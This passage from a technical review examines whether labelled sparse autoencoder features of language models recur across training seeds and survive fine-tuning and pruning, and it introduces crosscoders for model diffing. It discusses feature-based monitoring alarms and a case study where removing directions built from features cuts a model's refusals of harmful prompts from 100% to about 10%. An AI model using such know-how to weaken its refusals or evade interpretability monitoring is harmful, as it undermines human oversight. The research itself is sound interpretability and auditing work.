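Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. The unstable features of an SAE were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, which measures roughly how many dimensions a set of vectors is spread across, was 59–65% of the full dimension, compared with 80–81% for stable features. The main subspace of the unstable features in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable features of the others, so the region recurs between runs even though the individual directions in it don't.

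Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data to test whether this could explain instability. Of 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. TopK SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but matched the other 20 across seeds only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though the researchers acknowledge that not every unstable feature in a real model necessarily arises this way.

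A monitoring system may not need the individual features. An alarm that measures activity in the whole subspace might keep working with a new dictionary when an alarm based on one feature in that subspace fails. A written label is harder to transfer, because a subspace that mixes many word fragments has no obvious short description.

Combining several runs can produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability. After about 2 million tokens of further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its average label score was slightly higher (0.85 against 0.82), but it did a little worse on two other benchmarks. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to make stable features dominate. Some of the chosen features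 became less reproducible during the extra training, which suggests less stable directions help with reconstruction.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so a developer with one labelled dictionary may want to know which of its features are likely to recur. Lim and colleagues tried to predict this from the dictionary itself. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M for each of several values of $K$, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs.

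The best single predictor of whether a feature would recur was its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which Lim and colleagues call neighbour crowding. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run should have to find an isolated direction, whereas a crowded region leaves more freedom. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts for which every run learns features, while some isolated features arise by chance from the starting point.

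With $K = 64$, crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Activation frequency scored only 0.610, and a combination of six simple statistics scored 0.869. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than guessing until the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range, which raised its score to 0.772.

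Such a prediction could help a developer decide which labels need the most checking. It can't establish that a particular feature will recur, and it applies only to another SAE of the same model, so a model update could still remove a feature that scores well.

### Why the published figures range from 3% to 93%

The type of SAE has a large effect. These are results from Gerasimov and colleagues for dictionaries of 16,384 features at the same layer of GPT-2:

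| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $K$. The more stable types generally explain less of the variation in activations. A developer who wants labels to last may have to accept a dictionary that misses more of the model's computation, or do several training runs and pool the results.

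Stability can be much lower at large values of $K$. At the end of training, Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable at $K = 64$, 56% at $K = 128$ and only 3% at $K = 256$. Most features in the $K = 256$ dictionary were rarely or never active, but even among those in regular use, only about 16% were stable. More training improves stability up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share of features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

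Some higher figures are average similarities rather than the share of features that matched. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. They pair features with the Hungarian algorithm and average the absolute cosine over all pairs. The average would be 0.80 if, for example, three-quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.35. They also chose each SAE's settings to give the highest consistency, so an SAE tuned for reconstruction may well score lower.

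In this study, unlike the others, TopK SAEs had a higher average similarity than standard ReLU SAEs. The standard SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered their average. Within TopK SAEs too, features active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the most frequent group averaged 0.96. Because the results differ between studies, a developer can't assume that a published ranking of SAE types will hold for a different model or different settings.

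Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency routinely, since nobody can reuse a dictionary's labels if its features don't recur. But their experiments on artificial data also show that two runs can disagree without either being wrong. When an SAE had 160 features to represent 80 true ones, its best features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. With more features than it needed, each SAE had several good ways to represent the same concept.

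Very small dictionaries can agree almost completely. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained SAEs with 15 features to sort a reasoning model's sentences into types of reasoning step. Across five seeds, 93.3% of features matched on average, or 14 of the 15. This supports the finding that smaller dictionaries are more stable, but these SAEs are trained on averages over whole sentences, and their categories are too broad to include a concept as specific as "medication dosages".

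Peng, Kleinberg and Garg provide a direct comparison of sizes. They compared pairs of SAEs that differed only in seed, using one-to-one matches between decoder directions:

| Features in dictionary | Active features ($K$) | Share matched | Number matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 3,564 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 17,856 |

The share of features that are reproducible falls as the dictionary grows, but their number rises from 470 to nearly 18,000. A larger dictionary gives a developer more features that would recur, but also more that wouldn't. Part of the fall in share at the largest size may come from the higher $K$.

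These SAEs were trained on the output of Gemini's embedding model, which produces one vector for a whole text. Activations inside a chatbot, with one vector per token at each layer, may behave differently. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest testing these next.

They explain the pattern with a theory in which representations are built from a fixed set of basic features. If the theory is right and the sparsity is set suitably, a small SAE recovers the most common features and a larger one recovers those plus rarer ones. About 73% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAE had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features, which fits the theory. Paulo and Belrose's view predicts less agreement of this kind. The results don't settle which view is right for language models in general, but both allow for many rare features that differ from run to run.

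The text used to train an SAE also affects which features it learns. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs of 16,384 features on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. If a developer trains the new SAE on newer documents than those used for the old one, some features will differ for that reason alone.

### Do matched features behave alike?

The shares above are based only on feature directions. Lim and colleagues also compared activity on the same tokens and found that features with matching directions tended to have similar activity. The median correlation between a stable feature and its best match was 0.90 for $K = 64$ and $K = 128$. For the second-best match, the median was no higher than 0.03, so the best matches were not just neighbours that happened to point in a similar direction.

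Matched features with more similar directions also had more similar labels. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Each average covers 20 pairs, and both labels in each pair were new. The ratings don't show whether the first feature's label would predict the second feature's activity, which someone copying labels across would need to know.

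Effects on output match less reliably. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested them in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li removed one feature's contribution from a layer, recorded how the model's output changed, and then did the same with the feature's match in an SAE trained from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of all matched pairs passed, including weak matches in the count. None passed when Li shuffled the partners.

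A simple calculation shows why the usual threshold is too low for this purpose. Let $c$ be the cosine of the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine of the two features' strengths across tokens, and $r$ the overall size of the second feature's strengths relative to the first. At the layer where the features are removed, the squared difference between their contributions, as a share of the first contribution's squared size, is

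$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

For any given $c$ and $\rho$, the squared difference is lowest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Li's limit of half the size corresponds to a squared difference of 0.25, which requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Two features with a cosine of 0.7 have a squared difference of at least 0.51, even if they are active on exactly the same tokens. The calculation covers only that layer, and later layers could shrink or enlarge the difference, but its predictions of the result at the output were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs. A rule that needs only the SAE weights was wrong for at most 3.4%. It predicted a pass if the decoder cosine was at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71.

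Language models may give different pass rates, but the calculation applies to any SAE with this kind of decoder. A cosine just above 0.7 may be enough to suggest which old label to try on a new feature, but a record of the feature's effect needs a new test.

Connections between features are also hard to transfer. An attribution graph estimates how much a change in a feature at one layer would raise or lower a feature at the next. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs for two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M from six seeds and tried to rebuild each seed's graph from another's. A reconstruction scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than an empty graph.

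One-to-one matching scored only 0.22. Writing each feature as a weighted sum of a few features from the SAE trained with the other seed raised this to 0.57, which is consistent with different runs dividing the same space differently. Only 20% of decoder directions could be represented by a single direction from the other SAE.

Attribution graphs usually show only active features, which causes a further loss. For the part of the graph that connects one seed's active features, the weighted sums scored 0.85 when drawn from every feature in the other SAE, but 0.47 when drawn only from the features active there. Most of this loss came from features just below the TopK cutoff. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. An influence that passes through an active feature in one SAE may therefore pass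 partly through a feature that narrowly misses the cutoff in another. If a developer documents a chain of features as the explanation for a behaviour, a new dictionary could show a different chain even if the model hasn't changed.

### Neurons as an alternative

Labelling neurons instead of SAE features avoids the dependence on the SAE's random seed. This is only useful if individual neurons are interpretable. Researchers have long doubted that they are, because of superposition, but recent work is more encouraging. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE features, and used this to trace circuits directly through neurons. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main role, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers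 report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

After fine-tuning a model, a developer can look up the same neuron and test its old label without matching dictionaries. But the label may no longer be correct, because fine-tuning can change both what activates the neuron and how later layers use its output.

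Documenting neurons instead of SAE features also has drawbacks. A concept such as medication dosages may involve several neurons, so its record would have to list them all. A model's number of neurons is fixed, whereas a developer can train a larger SAE to look for more specific concepts. And if the developer trains a new model from scratch, records of the old model's neurons don't carry over.

### The baseline for an update

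A mismatch between SAEs trained before and after an update is weak evidence that features changed unless it is clearly larger than the mismatch between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. Suppose two SAEs trained on the old model with different seeds match on 75% of their features, and an SAE trained on the updated model matches the first on 73%. The developer has no good evidence that the update changed any features. If the updated model's SAE matched on only 40%, the update would probably account for most of the additional mismatch, provided that the SAEs were otherwise trained the same way.

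The same recipe means the same type of SAE, number of features, $K$, training length and training text, since each of these affects agreement. It also means handling the order of the text in the same way. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order fixed between seeds, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes features easier to match. In Li's attribution graphs, two SAEs with the same starting point but different data orders lost nearly as much agreement as two with different seeds when only active features were counted (0.34 against 0.38). A baseline with a fixed order will overstate the agreement to expect when the updated model's SAE processes the text in a new order.

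An overall share can also hide the loss of a few important features, so it helps to know how stable each feature was before the update. It is unsurprising if the new dictionary lacks a feature that appeared in only 30% of runs, but the absence of one that appeared in 98% deserves investigation. Chance can still explain some of these absences. Gerasimov and colleagues' anchor SAE has about 8,550 stable features. If each had exactly a 5% chance of being missing from a new run, about 430 would be missing even without an update, but only about 21 would be missing from both of two independent new runs. A developer who finds a stable feature missing should therefore train a second SAE on the updated model before recording the feature as lost.

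## Do labelled features survive fine-tuning and compression?

Fine-tuning and pruning start from the old model's weights, so a developer can keep the labelled SAE frozen and run it on the changed model. The decoder directions and labels then stay the same, but each feature can activate on different inputs and affect the output differently.

### Running the old dictionary on the new model

Researchers usually start with two measurements. One is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the variation in the new activations that the old SAE fails to rebuild:

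$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $x_t$ is the new model's activation on token $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ is the old SAE's reconstruction of it, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the average.

For the other measurement, researchers run the new model up to the SAE's layer, replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and record how much the next-token prediction loss rises. The two measurements can disagree because an SAE may miss a lot of variation that hardly affects the predictions, or a little that affects them strongly.

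In 2024, interpretability researchers tested whether SAEs trained on several base models also worked on the chat versions. An SAE trained on the base version of Mistral 7B explained 68% of the variance in that model's activations and 61% in the chat model's. An SAE trained on the chat model explained 69% of the variance in the chat model's activations. Inserting the base SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the chat SAE. Results were similar for a small Qwen model.

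These figures exclude tokens with unusually large activations, which the base SAE reconstructed very badly. These tokens make up less than 1% of the total and are mostly text-opening markers and line breaks. Training the SAE on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens, compared with the original 800 million, fixed most of this problem. But the extra training changes the SAE's weights, so the developer has to recheck the dictionary's labels. The developer could instead attach the new model to a shared dictionary.

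The first-generation Gemma 2B was the exception. Its base SAE failed on the chat version, whose weights had moved unusually far from the base model's. Kutsyk and colleagues (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested a version of this chat model with further fine-tuning on Python, alongside a maths fine-tune of Mistral 7B:

| | Mistral 7B, maths | Gemma 2B, Python |
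|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of base and fine-tuned activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Variance explained, base model | 68% | 97% |
| Variance explained, fine-tuned model | 58% | −1,027% |
| Loss increase, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Loss increase, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |

The negative figure means that the SAE's squared error was about 11 times the variance, so always outputting the average would have been far more accurate. Nearly half of the Gemma SAE's features had never been active in the base model, and almost all of these became active in the fine-tuned one. They were only weakly active in the sample that Kutsyk and colleagues examined. Comparing the activations first takes little computation and would have warned a developer about this failure.

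In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the test. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction was 5–10% worse overall, mostly because the text had changed. Moving from web pages to conversations while keeping the base model raised FVU by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The Qwen SAEs hardly got worse, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data. A developer who tests an old SAE only on a new chatbot's conversations could easily blame fine-tuning for a loss that the old model would also show on those conversations.

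How well an SAE works on a fine-tuned model also depends on its layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many passes instead of writing from left to right. They inserted SAEs trained on the base model and on the instruction-tuned version into the instruction-tuned model. At five layers from 1 to 23, the two had almost the same effect. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the instruction-tuned one, including on the model's own answers to instructions. Galichin and colleagues only tested layers up to about three-quarters of the way through each model, so they could have missed a similar failure near the output.

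### Why good reconstruction doesn't validate the labels

A low FVU shows that combinations of the old directions can still rebuild the new activations, but not that each label is still correct. Suppose fine-tuning swapped the roles of two features, so that the one labelled "medication dosages" became active on football scores and vice versa. The SAE would rebuild the activations as well as before, but both labels would be wrong. Neither FVU nor the rise in loss would reveal the swap, although real fine-tuning is unlikely to produce one this neat.

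The second sense of survival, activation on the same inputs, has to be checked one feature at a time. Kutsyk and colleagues sampled about 1,000 regularly active features for each pair of models, ran the same texts through both models, and correlated each feature's activation strengths between them. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and its maths version, strong evidence that most of these features were still active on the same tokens. However, the texts came from the SAE's original training data, and the features may have changed more on maths problems.

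For Gemma 2B the average correlation was only 0.39, but about 10% of the features were above 0.8. Some features may therefore remain usable even when the SAE as a whole fails, though Kutsyk and colleagues warn that this could be noise. They didn't read the texts that activated these features, so they can't say whether the features are still interpretable.

They also tried to check the third sense, effect on output, by multiplying each decoder direction by the old and new models' output vocabulary matrices and comparing the results. The similarity was 0.952 even for Gemma. They later added a correction saying that both calculations used the same decoder direction, so the high similarity mainly showed that the vocabulary matrix had hardly changed. A developer who used this comparison with a frozen SAE would make the same mistake.

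### Similar activations, different features

Activations can look almost unchanged when the active features are quite different. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, already an instruction-tuned model, separately on four tasks. Chopra then compared its activations before and after, and did the same for the feature strengths from a frozen SAE with 262,000 features. These are the average cosine similarities at the end of training:

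| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Tool calling changed the features least, but it had only 50 training examples, compared with 2,000 for each of the others.

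The gap may arise because all activations share a large component. Suppose every activation contains the same constant vector of length 10, plus a perpendicular part of length 2 that varies with the text. If fine-tuning replaces the varying part with an unrelated one of the same length, the cosine between the old and new activations is still 100/104, or 0.96. An SAE subtracts a constant vector before encoding, so its features could change completely. A high cosine between raw activations is therefore poor evidence that labels survived, although a low one is a useful warning.

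Galichin and colleagues found a similar turnover in chat models. They looked at tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of tokens in a typical model. On these tokens, 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both, depending on the model and layer. Activations changed most on these tokens, so overlap across all text is probably higher.

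Some of this turnover may come from the SAE, since a tiny change in the activation can move a feature across the TopK cutoff, as in Li's attribution graphs. To see how much turnover to expect from the encoder alone, one could add random noise to the old activations, matching the size of the fine-tuning change. Neither study reports this control.

Fine-tuning also changes some features more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 maths examples and found that the 100 most affected features accounted for 25% of the total change. Switching off the most affected features quickly damaged the model's performance at maths, while switching off random features did not.

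Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which features fine-tuning would change. They put worked solutions from the training set into the original model's prompt and recorded which features responded most. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Before fine-tuning begins, a developer could use this method to list the labels to recheck, though features outside the list would still need spot checks. Zhang and colleagues assumed, but didn't test, that each feature keeps its meaning during fine-tuning.

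### Does fine-tuning reuse old concepts?

Galichin and colleagues interpret their results as feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, and recombines old concepts instead of creating new ones. If they are right, an old label may still describe the concept, and the developer mainly has to update the record of where the feature is active and what it does.

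The same measurements fit other explanations. A direction might have taken on a new meaning, which would make its label wrong. The model might also have learned a new direction, which the old SAE can only approximate by combining existing features. Because the old SAE is frozen, it can't gain features, so this test alone can't rule out that fine-tuning created new ones. Looking for them requires training a dictionary on the new model as well, for example a crosscoder.

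The strongest evidence for reuse is a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Subtracting a chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones gives a direction that controls refusal. Galichin and colleagues chose the 64 features from the base model's SAE whose strength in the chat model rose most on harmful instructions, and combined their decoder directions to approximate this refusal direction. Removing the combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as did removing the refusal direction itself. Adding the combination made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts. The 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in the base model worked much less well, and only five features were in both sets.

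This shows that directions from the old dictionary can control a behaviour that appeared in fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the concepts stayed the same. The combination had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounts for only $0.51^2$, or about 26%, of that direction's squared length. The other 74% could include something the old SAE has no feature for. Galichin and colleagues also used different prompt formats for the two models. They read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break, which could explain some of the difference between the two sets of features.

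They also don't report whether the old labels of the 64 features fit their new activity. Suppose a feature labelled "legal warnings" is now active at the end of every harmful request. The model might be preparing a warning, in which case the label still fits, or it might now use the direction for harmful requests in general. Telling these apart would require new examples and a new test of the label.

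Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tracked individual features through instruction tuning. They searched the base version of Gemma 2 2B for a feature that predicts when the model is about to write faulty code. The best feature's F1 score fell from 0.821 in the base model to 0.772 in the instruction-tuned model, and they conclude that error detection remained reliable.

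These scores are much less impressive next to a simple baseline. If a share $p$ of programs is faulty, predicting "faulty" every time has a precision of $p$ and catches every fault, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

The base model failed on 70.1% of problems and the instruction-tuned model on 61.6%, so always predicting failure would score about 0.82 and 0.76. The feature did about as well as this in both models, and most of the fall in its score would be expected because the tuned model writes fewer faulty programs. The feature's AUROC, a measure on which a constant prediction scores 0.5, was only about 0.6 in the base model.

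Their steering results are more informative about survival. Adding another feature's direction corrected 4.04% of the base model's faulty programs and, at the same steering strength, 2.93% of the instruction-tuned model's. This supports survival in the third sense, though the effect was weaker in the tuned model. Steering with this feature would still be a poor way to fix code, because it also broke 14.66% of the base model's correct programs.

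Studies that train a new SAE for each model suggest that more features are lost. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, trained a one-layer model on English and Python, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple children's stories. They counted a feature as persisting if its strengths correlated above 0.8 with those of some feature in the new model. Only 959 of the original features, about 6% of the dictionary, persisted in either copy. Many of the surviving features that they could easily classify tracked punctuation or formatting.

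A feature for assigning values to variables persisted in both copies, even the one fine-tuned on stories. A feature for Python's "except" clauses, which handle errors, did not persist in the Lua model. Its closest match there, with a correlation of 0.41, still responded to "except" but was seven times more active on other tokens, so the old label would have described only part of its activity.

The 6% figure probably overstates the loss, because each model had its own newly trained SAE and dictionaries vary between training runs. A one-layer model may also change more than a large one when it learns a new programming language. But a concept can disappear or become part of a broader one when it no longer helps the model predict the new training data. The reuse explanation leaves this out, and the "except" feature is a plausible example of it.

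Incorrect labels can also be mistaken for changes in the model. Chopra moved the original model's activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed them, recorded which features switched on or off most often, and looked up their labels on Neuronpedia. Many of these labels concerned programming, even though the fine-tuning task did not, and Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated features. However, the "40% code features" at layer 22 after training on logical relations were only four features out of ten. Chopra also didn't check the labels, so these features might have been responding to something broader than code all along, such as structured text. The switches are predictions about the fine-tuned model, since they come from altering the original model's activations.

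The best starting assumption is that most feature labels can be reused after light fine-tuning, because feature strengths matched closely in the Mistral maths model. This assumption is weaker for the features that changed most, which are likely to matter most to an auditor who wants to know what the fine-tuning did.

### Pruned models

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. The study then ran the original models' Gemma Scope SAEs on the pruned versions.

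The table compares the SAEs' errors with the pruned models' perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, and a value of 64 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Weights removed | FVU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, magnitude | 0.024 | 333 |
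| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, Wanda | 0.016 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | Over 1 million |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, magnitude | 0.369 | 2,359 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 0.283 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 303,290 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 0.373 | 904 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that developers can keep using existing SAEs on Wanda-pruned models with up to half the weights removed. The Gemma 3 results show that a low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) isn't enough to support this. With half its weights removed by Wanda, the model could barely predict text, yet the SAE still missed only 2.4% of the variance. With 30% removed, Wanda gave a lower FVU than magnitude pruning but much worse predictions. The Gemma 2 result at 30% Wanda pruning is more encouraging because neither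 FVU nor perplexity rose much, although the unpruned model's perplexity was already unusually high in this test.

A few very large components of the activations may explain the low FVU in Gemma 3. If they hold most of the variance and pruning does not change them, an SAE can have a low FVU while missing most of what the model needs to predict text. Consistent with this, the researchers' own SAEs for the same model, trained on activations rescaled so that every entry had equal variance, left 36.7% of the variance unexplained before any pruning.

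Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and matched their decoder directions to those from the original models, using a cosine threshold of 0.7. With 30% of Gemma 3's weights removed, 67% of features matched after Wanda and 52% after magnitude pruning. For Gemma 2, the figures were 79% and 21%.

These matches are hard to interpret because the SAEs shared a seed. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model with different seeds, only 1–4% of features matched. They treat this as a low noise level that the pruning results clearly exceed. But SAEs with the same seed matched far more often even though they were trained on different models, so the shared seed may explain much of the apparent survival.

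The shared seed could also explain the most surprising result, that rare features survived pruning better than common ones. In Gemma 3 with 30% magnitude pruning, 76% of the rarest fifth of features matched, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that rare features depend on specialised weights that pruning is less likely to disrupt. However, a rarely active feature also gets few updates while the SAE trains, so it may stay close to its starting direction, which was the same in both SAEs. Comparing SAEs with different seeds would help distinguish the two explanations. Until someone does this, a developer shouldn't assume that a rare safety-relevant feature is robust to pruning.

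Their test of effects on output is also inconclusive. Switching off well-matched features changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amount as switching off poorly matched ones, with a difference of at most 1.2%. Borobia and colleagues infer that a stable direction doesn't make a feature more important to the output. But they compared the original predictions with those from a reconstruction that lacked the feature, so the SAE's reconstruction error probably caused most of the change in both cases. Comparing reconstructions with and without the feature would isolate its effect.

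The study covers models of 1–2 billion parameters that received no training after pruning. It doesn't test quantization, so a developer who stores weights at lower precision still needs to run the same checks.

### Training that limits feature drift

Instead of measuring drift afterwards, a developer can penalise it during fine-tuning. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, do this to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks as it learns new ones. They run a frozen SAE on the model throughout training and measure how far each feature moves from a reference value. For feature $i$, the average drift is

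$$d_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left| z_i^{\text{new}}(t) - z_i^{\text{ref}}(t) \right|$$

where $z_i(t)$ is the feature's strength on token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. They then add two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \max(0,\, d_i - \varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, \varepsilon_p m_i - d_i)^2$$

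The score $m_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the new task uses feature $i$, and $p_i = 1 - m_i$. The first penalty applies when a feature the task doesn't use drifts by more than the allowance $\varepsilon_s$. If the allowance is 0.1, a drift of 0.08 adds no penalty, while a drift of 0.3 adds one proportional to $0.2^2$. The second penalty applies when features the task uses move too little. Without it, the model could avoid forgetting by failing to learn the new task.

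This version stores no earlier data. A replay version keeps activations from 200 training sequences per earlier task and penalises changes to any feature on those sequences. It also covers inactive features by comparing their encoder values before the cutoff is applied.

Ning and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on eight tasks in sequence, including summarising meetings and completing code. After the last task, the average score was 0.379 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.539 with feature protection that stores no data, and 0.559 with replay. An older method that protects important weights scored 0.524, and the difference between it and feature protection without stored data was within the variation between training runs. On ten biomedical tasks, replay scored 0.620 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.482, while feature protection without stored data gained only 0.019 over ordinary fine-tuning.

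These scores measure whether the model can still do its earlier tasks. Ning and colleagues didn't test whether labels still predicted when features were active. The replay version comes closest to protecting labels because it keeps each feature's response to the stored texts roughly constant, which is survival in the second sense. The other version pushes the new task's features to change. If a developer fine-tuned a medical chatbot on questions about doses, those features would include the one labelled "medication dosages".

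The penalty also can't detect changes in the part of the activation that the SAE misses. Public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B explained only about 57% of the variance on the data that Ning and colleagues used, so they trained their own, which explained about 90%. With a poor SAE, the measured features could stay stable while the model changed elsewhere, and the old labels would still score well while describing less of what the model does. A developer who trains with such a penalty should test labels on texts outside the stored set and also check whether FVU has risen.

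## How can one find the features that an update added, removed or changed?

A frozen SAE has no feature for a concept that the update introduced. A feature found only in a newly trained SAE may come from the training run rather than the update. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so there is no need to match two SAEs. Researchers call comparing models this way model diffing, after the diff tools that programmers use to compare versions of a file.

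### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. They run the same text through both models and take an activation from each, $h^{\text{old}}$ and $h^{\text{new}}$. The encoder combines the two into a single strength for each feature $j$:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j^{\text{old}} \cdot h^{\text{old}} + e_j^{\text{new}} \cdot h^{\text{new}} + b_j)$$

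These strengths form a shared code. Two separate decoders then rebuild the two activations from it:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{old}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{old}} + b^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{new}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}$$

Each feature therefore has one strength per token but two decoder directions, one for each model. Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{old}} - \hat{h}^{\text{old}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{new}} - \hat{h}^{\text{new}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert \right)$$

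The last term adds the lengths (norms) of the two directions, which pushes a feature's direction towards zero in the model where the feature is less useful. If the norms are 1 and 0.1, reducing the smaller one to zero lowers their sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, the same change would lower it by only 0.005.

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in both models if it is active on the same inputs, which is the second sense of survival. The feature's direction can differ between the models, so researchers can check the first sense afterwards by comparing the two decoders. Crosscoders also work with more than two models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses one to follow features through successive snapshots of a single training run. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and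 colleagues instead fine-tune the old dictionary to see how its features change.

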